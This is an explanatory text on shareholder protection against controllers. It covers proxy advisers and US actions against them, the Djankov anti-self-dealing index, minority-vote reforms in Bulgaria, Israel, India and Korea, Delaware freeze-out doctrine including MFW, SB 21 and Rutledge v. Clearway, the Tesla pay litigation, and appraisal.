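*Proxy advisers* study proposals and sell voting recommendations to many investors, who share the cost. A proxy is a form by which a shareholder authorises someone else to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have more than 90% of the American market. Many small fund managers follow an adviser on almost every vote, but large ones often do not. A study that Bebchuk and Hirst cite found that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes, while BlackRock has put the advisers' effect on pay votes at 15% to 25%.

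Critics accuse the two firms of having too much power and of pursuing political aims. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes American measures against them since July 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC could not regulate voting advice under its rules on soliciting votes. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation that November, and in December President Trump ordered several agencies to look for other ways to regulate the firms. In April 2026 the Labor Department said that advisers to workplace pension plans may owe legal duties to the plans' members. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it had no plans to challenge ISS under antitrust law, but it did not find that ISS had broken the law.

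Texas, Kansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed laws that require advisers to make extra disclosures when they recommend a vote against management. Recommending a vote for management requires no extra disclosures, so the laws make it more expensive to advise shareholders to oppose management than to support it. By the end of October 2026, federal judges had temporarily blocked all the laws except Kentucky's, but had not made final rulings. That September, ISS asked a court to reject an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026).

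Small shareholders may also lose a cheap way to raise an issue. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholders' proposals in the voting papers they send to all shareholders. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published in September, would abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and company documents, which can be strict, as SpaceX's 3% threshold shows.

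Another part of the plan would let companies vote on certain shareholder proposals with the shares of owners who return a proxy without instructions, unless those owners tick a box to refuse. Passive owners could then add to management's votes without knowing it. The plan was not final at the end of 2026. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) set out arguments for investors who were asking Congress in December to oppose it.

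### Handing the analysis to AI

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis for its American votes (Fortune, 2026). It replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026). In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, the bank called itself the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside advisers for these votes.

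AI could reduce the cost of studying a vote much further than proxy advisers have. If an analysis cost one cent, the $10,000 owner would find it worth buying whenever the chance of deciding the vote was better than one in 10,000. Cheaper analysis would also let index fund managers look at thousands of companies that now get almost no attention. But it does not help if the company's accounts hide what the controller takes, or if the controller already has enough votes to win.

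## Rules that restrain self-dealing

Small shareholders have little reason to study a deal, and a controller with enough votes can ignore them anyway. According to Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), in *The law and economics of self-dealing*, almost no country leaves self-dealing to the market, because insiders would enrich themselves, and none bans all trade between companies and their controllers, because some deals between related companies make good business sense. Countries rely instead on disclosure, approval by independent directors, votes by the other shareholders, lawsuits and public penalties.

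### A deal to buy used trucks

Djankov and colleagues asked lawyers in 102 countries how their law would treat a hypothetical deal. Mr James owns 60% of Buyer, a listed food manufacturer, and 90% of Seller, a chain of hardware stores. Seller has closed many of its stores and has idle trucks, and James proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash equal to 10% of Buyer's assets. He sits on Buyer's five-member board and chose two of the other directors. His son is Buyer's chief executive.

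Buyer may need the trucks, but for every 100 it overpays Seller, James loses 60 through his 60% stake in Buyer and gains 90 through his 90% stake in Seller. He ends up 30 better off, and Buyer's other shareholders lose 40. Lawyers in 72 countries confirmed their answers about this case. The answers describe the rules as of May 2003.

### Disclosure

Some countries made Buyer and James reveal the deal before anyone approved it. Buyer had to disclose everything important about the deal in 57% of common law countries, but in only 25% of civil law countries. Few small shareholders would read these disclosures. Djankov and colleagues suggest that disclosure works because journalists criticise bad deals and large outside shareholders challenge them. To judge the price, these readers need to know what similar trucks cost elsewhere.

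A controller can comply with a disclosure rule and still hide the terms of a deal, as Enron's pipeline subsidiary did when it reported a debt but gave the interest rate for only a small part of it. A controller can also move the benefit outside the rule. After Korea made companies publish directors' pay above a certain level, some directors took pay cuts or gave up their formal positions, according to a study by Ra and Kim cited in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019). The pay cuts helped shareholders, but a director who gives up a formal position may keep the influence that came with it.

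### Approval by independent directors

Italy relied mainly on directors who had no stake in the deal. James had to declare his interest and abstain, an internal auditor reviewed the purchase, and Buyer had to publish the terms within 15 days of the board's approval. The other directors then needed to judge for themselves what the trucks were worth.

The weakness is that the controller picks the directors. If only James abstains, the two directors he chose make up half of the remaining four, and with 60% of the votes he decides whether any of the four keeps the job. Once they had approved the deal, Italian courts would generally not cancel it, and shareholders could not hold James liable. Delaware also let the board approve such a deal, but its judges could then examine whether it was fair.

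### A vote without the controller

Under a *majority-of-the-minority* rule, the deal needs the approval of most of the shares that the controller does not hold. James's 60% are not counted, so the other 40% decide. A fund with 8% of Buyer holds a fifth of the shares that count, so it has much more reason to study the deal than it would before an ordinary vote.

The shareholders can only vote yes or no, so they have to judge both the price and whether Buyer would be better off without the trucks. In 2003 British companies had to send their shareholders a document with all the important facts, in which the independent directors called the terms fair and confirmed that an outside adviser agreed. The slides *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2018) list Australia, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Ontario among the other places that had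 adopted such votes.

A controller can try to avoid the vote by splitting a large purchase into pieces too small to require one, or by calling it ordinary business. In France, a deal on "normal" terms needed no vote, but companies almost always held one anyway because courts could cancel a harmful deal made without one. A controller may also have friends among the shareholders whose votes still count.

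Minority votes can hurt a company's investment decisions even when they restrain self-dealing. Jin and Wu, in *The impact of the classified voting system on corporate investment and equity value*, studied a Chinese rule that required minority approval for certain proposals by managers. After the rule, companies adjusted their investment less to their profitability, and investors put a lower value on the companies' growth opportunities. Jin and Wu attribute this to giving decisions to people who lack the information to make them. The information gap would probably be wider if an AI system ran the company and understood its business far better than the shareholders did.

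### Lawsuits and evidence

A shareholder who sues over the trucks usually does so on Buyer's behalf, because Buyer has suffered the loss. In 2003, a shareholder with 10% could bring such a case in 90% of common law countries, but in only 56% of countries whose law follows the French model. In two-thirds of civil law countries, no court could undo the deal, however unfair it was.

The shareholder must show that the price was unfair, and most of the proof is in the company's files. In Britain the shareholder could ask for whole categories of documents and question James, the controlling shareholder, directly. In Italy the shareholder had to identify each document, for example by title, author and date, which is difficult without having seen it. The judge, rather than the shareholder, questioned outside witnesses.

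Controllers can defend themselves by following the approval procedure carefully. British shareholders had good access to evidence but rarely won lawsuits over a deal once the other shareholders had approved it. Where the law allows it, a controller can also require shareholders to hold a large stake before they can sue, as SpaceX has done.

### Public penalties

Prosecutors and regulators can act without any effort from shareholders, but they need evidence too, and usually proof of intent or of a broken duty. A careful controller avoids most of the risk of punishment by disclosing the deal. If James hid his interest and his son completed the purchase without approval, 86% of the countries could send James to prison. If James followed every rule on disclosure and approval, he could be fined in only 36% of the countries, and the directors who approved the deal could be fined in 46%.

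### Scoring 72 countries

Djankov and colleagues turned the lawyers' answers into an *anti-self-dealing index*, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of four parts:

index = (V + D + R + L) / 4

V is 1 if the other shareholders must approve the deal and 0 if not. D measures disclosure and outside review before the deal, R measures disclosure in later reports, and L measures how easily a shareholder could prove wrongdoing in court. L is the average of five items, including the right to sue. A mandatory vote therefore adds 0.25 to a country's score, while the right to sue adds 0.05. These weights are a choice, but Djankov and colleagues got similar results when they combined the items by a statistical method instead. The index gives no credit for requiring approval by independent directors, so it provides no direct evidence on that tool. A separate index covers public penalties.

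Singapore scored 1 and Ecuador 0.08. The average was 0.66 in common law countries and 0.35 in civil law countries.

Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets and lower control premiums, the extra price that buyers pay for a controlling block. Djankov and colleagues calculated the changes in these outcomes associated with a two-standard-deviation rise in score, roughly the distance between a country with weak rules and one with strong rules. They did this separately for the rules that apply before a deal (V and D) and those that apply afterwards (R and L), controlling for income per person and the time courts took to collect on a bounced cheque.

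| | Average | Rules before the deal | Rules after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stock market, as a share of GDP | 59% | 32 points higher | 34 points higher |
| Control premium, as a share of equity (39 countries) | 11% | 9 points lower | 10 points lower |

These differences are almost implausibly large. Djankov and colleagues advise caution, because countries with strict self-dealing rules may also have other good laws and institutions. Switzerland's rules were very friendly to insiders, yet its stock market was one of the most valuable relative to the size of its economy.

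Public penalties showed no link with larger stock markets. But the index records only which penalties the law allowed, and Djankov and colleagues had no data on whether anyone imposed them.

### The dispute over legal origins

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Strict rules may help stock markets grow, but a country where many people own shares also has many voters who want strict rules. In Britain, share ownership became widespread before statutes gave shareholders strong protection.

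One answer is that most countries took their legal tradition from elsewhere long before they had modern stock markets, so the markets cannot have caused it. Djankov and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of each country's score that its legal tradition predicts, and the link with stock market size became even stronger. But this method works only if legal tradition affects stock markets solely through the rules on self-dealing. English law also brought other company and securities law with it, so the method may fail, as Djankov and colleagues accept.

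The older evidence on legal origins is less reliable. La Porta and colleagues compared share values in 27 countries using an earlier measure, the *anti-director rights index*, which scores countries out of six on matters such as voting by post and minority seats on the board. Spamann (2010), in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, rechecked the legal data and corrected the scores for 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the old and corrected scores was only 0.53, and more than a hundred articles had used the index.

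The corrected scores no longer showed stronger shareholder protection in common law countries than in civil law countries. The working paper *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008) also finds that the scores did not predict the size of stock markets, the spread of ownership or resilience in financial crises. These results contradicted some of the most influential claims in the field.

Djankov and colleagues responded to an early version of this criticism by defining the index more precisely and rescoring the countries. Spamann replied in *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity* that the new definitions restored some of the original results, but that those results depended on the parts of the index where reverse causation was most likely.

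Spamann's corrections do not apply to the anti-self-dealing index, which uses different questions and answers that the lawyers confirmed. The index may describe the law in 2003 well, but it compares countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show what would happen if one of them changed its rules.

### Bulgaria's 2002 law

Reforms give better evidence, especially when they affect only some companies or people. Bulgaria privatised more than a thousand companies in 1998 and listed them on its stock exchange. In Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes*, Bernard Black, who studied the reform, recalls that well-connected investors bought control cheaply, then diluted the minority or forced it out for almost nothing. Some people had expected investors to demand good laws once they owned shares.

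Atanasov and colleagues followed 822 of the companies. By 2003, 560 of them had increased their number of shares by at least a fifth in one year or left the exchange. Of the 492 that left, 386 had not traded for three months, and the law at the time let them leave without offering the other shareholders anything. New share issues were typically very large. In December 2000, when its shares traded at about 13 lev, Sofarma announced an issue at 1 lev that would multiply its number of shares more than sixfold. If the shares were really worth 13 lev, a shareholder who did not buy new ones would lose nearly four-fifths of that value.

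The new law, which the regulator enforced from the beginning of 2002, restricted both methods. A company that issued shares had to give every shareholder a right to buy them. Shareholders could sell this right on the exchange, so those who could not afford the new shares could still collect the value of the discount. A controller who reached 50%, 67% or 90% of the shares had to offer to buy the rest, and a company could leave the exchange only after its controller reached 90%. A majority of the minority shareholders and the regulator both had to approve the price. The regulator calculated its own minimum from the company's expected cash flow and the value of similar companies.

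Before the law, minority shareholders on average bought none of the new shares. Afterwards they bought about as many as their stakes entitled them to. Companies that had already left the exchange were not subject to the law and kept diluting their shareholders, which is good evidence that the law caused the change.

Freeze-out prices also rose. The ten offers made before the law were barely above the legal minimum, and none was later increased. After the law, buyers raised ten of 21 offers during the process, and the average final price was 74% above the recent market price. The average price relative to the companies' sales quadrupled.

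Atanasov and colleagues used each company's size, debt, profits and ownership to estimate how likely its controller had been to dilute or force out minority shareholders. Tobin's q rose by an additional 0.08 to 0.10 for each standard deviation of higher risk, compared with an average of 0.51 before the law. Most of the rise came in the first quarter of 2002.

The same difference in risk, however, went with a fall of five percentage points in the return on assets, compared with an average return of 4%. This suggests that controllers partly switched to taking profits, though the fall may have other causes. Investors still gained, because share values rose despite the lower profits.

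The study has limits. Half of the companies traded three times a year or less, and the new government also cut the capital gains tax. The law changed several rules at once, so nobody can separate the effect of the minority vote from the effects of the regulator and the tradable rights.

### Israel's veto on controllers' pay

Israel's 2011 reform was a more direct test of the minority vote. Before the reform, a controller who worked for the company needed the approval of a third of the minority for any pay above a low amount set by law, and the approval lasted indefinitely. The reform raised the threshold to a majority and required controllers and their relatives to seek new approval every three years.

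The deadline probably mattered as much as the threshold. Under the old rule, a controller who feared losing a vote could avoid calling one and keep the existing pay. Under the new rule, the pay stopped if shareholders did not approve it in time.

Other executives did not need this approval, so Fried and colleagues used them as a comparison group. They collected pay data for about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015 and compared each person's pay over time. Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less after the reform than they would have without it. The drop was about 20% at companies whose first deadline was in 2011, which had the least time to prepare.

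Some cuts were much larger than the average. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote. Ilan Ben Dov, the chairman of a mobile phone holding company, gave up 83% of his pay. Of the 773 approvals under the new rule, 36% came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other approvals.

Some controllers lost their pay altogether. Before the reform, about 6% of controllers disappeared from their company's published list of top earners each year. Afterwards 9% to 12% did, often after missing the deadline for a vote. About 50 stayed in their jobs for little or no money, and outsiders replaced about 30.

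Controllers did not seem to find another way to take the money. Dividends stayed about the same relative to profits. At 108 large companies, the value of other deals with related parties fell by about half relative to assets, probably because the reform also required a minority vote on these deals unless they were ordinary business. This evidence is weaker, since a smaller volume of deals can still be more unfair.

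Fried and colleagues found no significant rise in Tobin's q at the companies that cut controllers' pay. The savings were small. Controllers and their relatives earned about $400,000 on average, so a cut of 13% to 17% saved the company roughly $50,000 to $70,000 a year per person. Israel's reform shows that shareholders will use a veto when they have one, but it gives little evidence of whether they could stop a controller from selling a factory too cheaply.

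### India and Korea

India's Companies Act of 2013 required a shareholder vote on large deals with related parties. According to *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting* (He, Jain and Sunder, 2020), the aim was to reduce deals that took wealth from minority shareholders. *Do Majority‐of‐Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?* (Li, 2021) compared changes across companies and found that the rule significantly reduced the volume of related-party deals. Minority shareholders opposed some of these deals, and share prices rose when the rule passed.

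A fall in the number of deals is not always an improvement, because companies in a group may have good reasons to trade with or lend to one another, as Li (2022) points out in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*. But an earlier version of the study, which Fried and colleagues summarise, also found that the deals became more closely linked to profits after the reform, which suggests that the vote mainly stopped the worse ones.

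India also offers some evidence on penalties. Its stock exchanges had required independent directors and audit committees at many companies since the early 2000s, and in 2004 parliament added heavy penalties for breaking the listing rules. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna estimated that the rules and penalties together raised the value of the affected companies by more than 10%. This does not show that penalties would work without the rules.

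Korea's 1999 board reform applied only to large companies, so their share prices can be compared with those of smaller ones. Companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then almost $2 billion, had to fill half of their boards with outside directors and set up an audit committee. Bernard Black and Woochan Kim found that the share prices of these companies rose substantially relative to those of medium-sized companies when the reform came in. Investors evidently expected outside directors to help, but share prices don't measure how much self-dealing those directors later prevented.

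In July 2025 Korea extended directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as the company. A second law that summer requires large listed companies to allow *cumulative voting* from September 2026, which lets shareholders put all their votes on a few candidates instead of spreading them over every seat. In the company that earns 100, the outsiders have 80 of the 200 votes and would normally elect nobody. With cumulative voting, if five seats were open and the outsiders voted together, they could elect two directors and the controller would choose the other three.

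Korean share prices rose steeply in 2025, but so did demand for the memory chips that Korea's largest companies make. It is too early to tell how much the new laws contributed.

### Which tools have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how well researchers have tested each tool, which may differ from how useful it is.

| Tool | Best evidence | How much it depends on courts |
|---|---|---|
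| Minority vote | Israel's pay reform, with support from India and Bulgaria | Somewhat: a court or regulator must block deals that skip the vote and decide whose votes count |
| Independent directors | Share prices around Korea's size limit | Somewhat: directors who fear no lawsuit have less reason to resist the controller |
| Public penalties | India's penalties, but only together with board rules; no link across countries | Heavily: regulators or prosecutors must prove the offence |
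| Disclosure | Comparisons between countries | Little, except to punish false statements |
| Lawsuits | Comparisons between countries, with no reliable link to control premiums | Completely |

Disclosure probably matters more than its position suggests, because voters, directors and judges all need the information. Lawsuits may also deter more self-dealing than the evidence shows, because a controller who expects to lose in court may never propose the deal, and researchers can't easily count deals that nobody proposed.

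Courts have less to do when shareholders are protected by a vote or a tradable right than when they have to sue, because the judge doesn't have to work out a fair price. However, somebody still has to make the company hold the vote or issue the right. Bulgarian shareholders already had a right to buy new shares before 2002, but they could not sell it, had little time to use it, and the authorities often did not enforce the requirement to tell them about it.

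## Court review of controller deals and forced buyouts

The reforms in Israel and India gave minority shareholders more say while they remained owners. A controller can still end that ownership with a freeze-out, also called a squeeze-out. The other shareholders get one payment and lose their claim to the company's later earnings, so how well they do depends entirely on the price.

### How a freeze-out pays the controller

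Suppose a company has ten million shares that are worth 100 each but trade at 60. The controller owns seven million and forces the other shareholders to sell their three million at 70. They get 17% more than the market price, but the controller pays 210 million for shares worth 300 million and gains 90 million. In general, its gain is

number of shares bought × (value per share − price paid)

The shares may trade at 60 because the controller hasn't announced a profitable new product. Or investors may expect more tunneling, in which case the controller's own conduct has lowered the price it has to pay.

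Even if the market price is right on average, a controller gains by choosing when to buy out the other shareholders. Suppose the shares are always worth 100 but trade at 120 in half of all years and at 80 in the other half. A controller who buys only when the price is 80 can underpay by up to 20 a share, and the other shareholders cannot make it buy at 120. This would matter to people who own shares in AI companies mainly for the growth, because a forced buyout just before that growth would leave all of it to the controller.

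*The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) describes two ways a controller can buy out the other shareholders. In a merger, a committee of independent directors usually negotiates with the controller, and then the board and the shareholders vote. Unless the merger terms provide otherwise, a controller with 70% of the shares can vote all of them. In a tender offer, the controller asks the other shareholders directly to sell. Once the controller has 90% of the votes, Delaware law lets it take the remaining shares in a *short-form merger*, which needs no shareholder vote.

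Some controllers have honest motives for a freeze-out. A company without outside shareholders avoids the cost of being listed, and Harvard Law School (2004) gives the extra requirements on listed companies as one reason freeze-outs had become more frequent.

### Fair process and fair price

Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide company disputes without a jury, hears many of the American lawsuits over controller deals and forced buyouts. When a controller is on both sides of a deal, the judges traditionally apply *entire fairness*, the strictest test in company law, which requires the controller to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Judges ask, for example, who chose the timing, whether anyone bargained for the minority, and what the shareholders knew when they voted.

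In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court traced the test through earlier cases. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a parent company bought out the other shareholders of its subsidiary without any attempt at arm's-length bargaining. Some of the subsidiary's directors were the parent's own people. The court held that anyone on both sides of a deal must prove the deal's entire fairness.

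Controllers' lawyers then looked for procedures that would satisfy the judges in advance. Under *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), an informed majority-of-the-minority vote moved the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued. Under *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), approval by a well-functioning independent committee did the same. But a judge still had to decide whether the deal was fair. That usually depended on disputed facts, so courts could rarely dismiss these cases early, and even a controller who had paid a fair price could face an expensive lawsuit.

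### Two approvals in place of a judge

In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed to apply the lenient business judgment rule to a freeze-out if the controller accepted both an independent committee and a minority vote. The case concerned Ronald Perelman's buyout of the other shareholders of M&F, which had once overpaid him for Panavision.

This rule, which lawyers call MFW, applies only if the controller makes the deal depend on both approvals from the start. The committee must also be independent, free to hire its own advisers and to refuse the deal, and careful in negotiating the price. The minority shareholders must be well informed, and nobody may coerce them.

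The Delaware Court of Chancery (2013) had earlier recorded the defendants' argument that the two approvals copy those in a sale between strangers. The committee stands in for the selling company's board, and the minority vote for the vote by all its shareholders. The approvals also make up for each other's weaknesses, since the committee can bargain and the outside shareholders don't owe their position to the controller.

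In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court extended MFW beyond freeze-outs in *Match Group*, a case about the media company IAC's separation from Match, a dating company it controlled. The court held that the same conditions apply whenever a controller is on both sides of a deal and gets a benefit that the other shareholders do not. A controller who used only one of the two approvals could shift the burden of proof but could not avoid the fairness test.

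### What shareholders got under looser review

Two Delaware rulings in 2001 created something close to an experiment. In *Siliconix*, the Court of Chancery exempted tender offers from the entire fairness test unless the controller coerced or misled shareholders. A month later, the Delaware Supreme Court exempted short-form mergers. A controller could then avoid the test by making a tender offer, reaching 90% ownership and taking the remaining shares in a short-form merger. Freeze-outs by ordinary merger were still subject to it.

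Subramanian's *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007) found that minority shareholders did significantly worse in tender offers than in mergers after the 2001 *Siliconix* ruling. He measured abnormal returns, the changes in share price around the announcement that general market movements do not explain. Restrepo then compared deals from before and after the ruling and found that the gap had opened only afterwards.

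In 2005, in a case about Cox Communications, a Chancery judge made the nonbinding suggestion that both routes should face the same test and that only deals with both approvals should escape it. Restrepo and Subramanian compared 79 freeze-outs announced between *Siliconix* and *Cox* with 66 announced between *Cox* and the first MFW ruling in 2013. The gap had disappeared in the later group. Tender offers had also become less common and minority votes more common, although about half of the merger freeze-outs still had no minority vote.

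This is fairly good evidence that stricter review raises the price, because the gap appeared and disappeared along with the difference in the law. But controllers chose which route to take, and with only 66 deals, a small remaining gap could have gone unnoticed.

Bates, Lemmon and Linck (2005), in *Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals*, reached the more favourable conclusion that the law and economic incentives were enough to deter self-dealing in these deals. They found that the minority received more than its proportional share of the gains when controllers announced a bid, and that its representatives bargained effectively. However, such studies measure gains from the market price before the bid. In the example, a rise from 60 to 70 would count as a gain for the minority, although the shares were worth 100.

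Investors who expect a cheap freeze-out will pay less for the shares in the first place, but Subramanian argues that the rules affect which deals happen as well as how money is divided. Suppose the company in the example would be worth 95 a share instead of 100 after leaving the stock market. The controller would lose 35 million on its own seven million shares but gain 75 million on the three million it bought at 70, so it would go ahead even though the deal would destroy 50 million of value. Review can also do harm, because a committee with the power to block a merger may stop some deals that would have created value, as Subramanian's *Fixing Freezeouts* (2005) points out.

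### Senate Bill 21

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced the *Match* rule with a more lenient one, known as SB 21:

| Approvals that end fairness review | Freeze-out by merger | Other deals with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| After *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) | None | Open question |
| After MFW (2014) | Both | Open question |
| After *Match* (2024) | Both | Both |
| After SB 21 (2025) | Both | Either one |

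The legislature kept both approvals, one by a committee and one by a minority vote, for "going private" deals, which include most freeze-outs. For other deals, such as the company buying a factory from its controller, either approval is enough. A controller who obtains neither can still defend the deal by proving that it was fair.

The new statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, also makes each approval easier to get. The board itself decides whether the committee members are independent. If it has found a listed company's director independent under stock exchange rules, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise, and the fact that the controller nominated the director is not enough. The minority vote needs only a majority of the votes cast, so if half of the minority's shares vote, the owners of just over a quarter of the minority's shares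 can approve the deal. The controller can also add this vote late, as long as the deal depends on it by the time shareholders receive the proposal.

SB 21 also narrows the definition of a controller. To qualify, a person needs a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to a majority holder's. An AI system that ran a company without votes or a right to choose directors would not meet this definition, however much the board relied on it. Bishop (2026) argues in *Influence Without Control* that SB 21 does not resolve the problem of control through contracts and economic dependence, and in some cases makes it worse.

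The law firm Jones Day's *Delaware Restores Balance and Provides Greater Certainty for Fiduciaries and Stockholders Alike* (2025) welcomes the change, arguing that clear rules help both directors and shareholders, and that people with no stake in a deal should be able to approve it. Legislators were also responding to companies that had left Delaware or were considering leaving. Kessler Topaz's *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections For Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations* denies that recent rulings had made the law unbalanced, and cites an academic report listing 36 Supreme Court decisions the bill would overrule. Neither firm is neutral, since Kessler Topaz represented the shareholder in *Match* and Jones Day advises companies. *DE Law Making It Harder to Challenge Certain Corporate Deals*, from Cohen Milstein, another firm that represents shareholders, says that lawyers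 who had defended Elon Musk in Delaware helped to write the bill.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust directors whom the controller can replace. If those directors bargain hard, requiring a second approval mostly adds delay and legal bills. If they don't, SB 21 lets the controller choose the weaker protection.

### The challenge in Rutledge v. Clearway

Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, sued, claiming that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for part of an Idaho wind project. The price had risen from $107 million to $117 million before the deal closed. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority had not voted on it. Under *Match* the majority shareholder would have had to face the fairness test, but under SB 21 the committee's approval could be enough to avoid that test.

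Rutledge argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to give shareholders a remedy. He also objected that SB 21 destroyed a claim he already had, because it covered earlier deals except those already in court by 17 February 2025.

The Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that shareholders can still sue in the same court and that judges still decide whether a controller has met the conditions. The legislature had also limited shareholders' claims before, for example by creating the short-form merger. On earlier deals, the judges doubted that Rutledge had lost any property, since he had only expected the old law to continue. Even if he had, the law's legitimate purpose was enough to uphold it.

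The judges decided only whether the legislature had the power to make this change, not whether it was good for shareholders. The ruling shows that a legislature can weaken minority shareholders' protection after they buy their shares, and even after the deal they want to challenge.

### How investors reacted

Freeze-out prices would be a poor measure of SB 21's effect, because freeze-outs still need both approvals, so researchers have looked at share prices instead. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. Around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse than the others, a loss of roughly $700 billion.

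The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Shares of companies with a shareholder who held more than 15% of the votes fell 1.5% relative to other Delaware companies, and shares of dual-class companies fell 2.3% relative to those with equal votes. The *Match* ruling, by contrast, had hardly moved share prices, which suggests that investors had been comfortable with the stricter rule.

In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates found no effect. They compared only companies in the S&P 500, over the more than five weeks from the bill's introduction to its signing. Other news during a period that long can easily hide a change of 1% or 2%. They acknowledge that their analysis lacks the usual controls for size and industry.

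The study by Khoo and Tallarita is the more careful of the two, and its pattern of losses fits the critics' explanation. But it relies on a few days of trading, when Delaware companies' share prices may have fallen for other reasons. The $700 billion is not an estimate of what controllers will take.

### The lawsuit over Musk's pay

The longest recent case on fairness review concerned Elon Musk's pay at Tesla and ended with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options in twelve blocks, each for shares equal to 1% of the company. He earned a block each time Tesla reached the next market value milestone, from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion, and also met a target for revenue or profit. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast. By January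 2023 Musk had earned all twelve blocks.

A shareholder sued over Musk's pay plan in June 2018. Musk held only 21.9% of the votes, but after a five-day trial the Court of Chancery ruled in 2024 that he had controlled this deal. He had set its pace, and the judge found no evidence that the board had bargained with him over its size. Nobody had compared the plan with pay at similar companies. The shareholders had voted without knowing about directors' important conflicts of interest. The judge found the plan unfair and cancelled all of it.

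Tesla then asked its shareholders to vote again and sent them a copy of the ruling. In June 2024 a majority of the shares not connected to Musk supported the plan. The judge refused to change her decision. She held that a company cannot reverse a judgment by creating new evidence after the trial, and found that Tesla's new voting documents were misleading too.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously restored Musk's pay plan, which was by then worth more than $100 billion, according to Simpson Thacher (2025). To cancel a contract, a court has to return both sides roughly to where they started, and Musk's six years of work could not be returned to him. The gains on shares he already owned did not count as pay for that work. The shareholder had dropped his requests for other remedies, so the court awarded him only $1. It also cut the $345 million fee awarded to his lawyers,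 according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

The justices disagreed on whether Musk and the directors had broken their duties and did not settle the question. As Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025) points out, they did not say the trial judge was wrong to find the pay unfair.

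The case is an awkward test because most outside shareholders seem to have wanted Musk to have the money. Tesla's value had risen far beyond the first milestone, and they may have thought the pay was worth it. The case also shows how delay can help a controller. The lawsuit lasted seven and a half years, and by the end Musk had done the work that made the plan impossible to undo.

The same lawsuit would now be harder to bring. Under SB 21, a person can no longer count as the controller of a single deal without being a controller in general, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Changes to Treatment of Conflicted Transactions* (2025), and 21.9% is well below the new minimum of a third. Some lawyers argue that SB 21's definition of a controller applies only to the new protections for controllers. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality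 of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) says *Rutledge* suggests the Delaware Supreme Court would disagree.

### Asking a court for the price

Shareholders in a freeze-out often have another remedy, called *appraisal*. Those who did not vote for the deal can turn down the price and ask a court to decide what their shares were worth, without having to show that anybody behaved badly. The court may settle on more or less than the deal price.

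Appraisal is expensive, and in Delaware only the shareholders who ask for it get the court's price. In the freeze-out at $70 a share, someone who received $10,000 for their shares would gain about $4,300 if the court valued them at $100 each. If lawyers and valuation experts cost $3 million, the shareholders who sue would need 100,000 shares in total to break even. If the owners of 5% of the minority's shares sue and win the full $100, the controller pays an extra $4.5 million and keeps $85.5 million of its $90 million gain.

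Appraisal may still become more common. *Pendulums*, by FRT, a company that works on investors' claims, predicts that SB 21 will push more shareholders towards it by making other lawsuits harder. The entertainment company Endeavor faced both kinds of claim after its controlling shareholder, Silver Lake, took it private.

European Union law instead regulates when a very large shareholder can force out the rest. Under the Takeover Directive of 2004, a bidder who has offered to buy all the shares and ends up with at least 90% can make the remaining shareholders sell at a fair price. Member states may raise this threshold to 95%. The bidder must act within three months of the end of the bid. The remaining shareholders have a matching right to make the bidder buy their shares, so they don't have to remain a tiny minority under a hostile controller.

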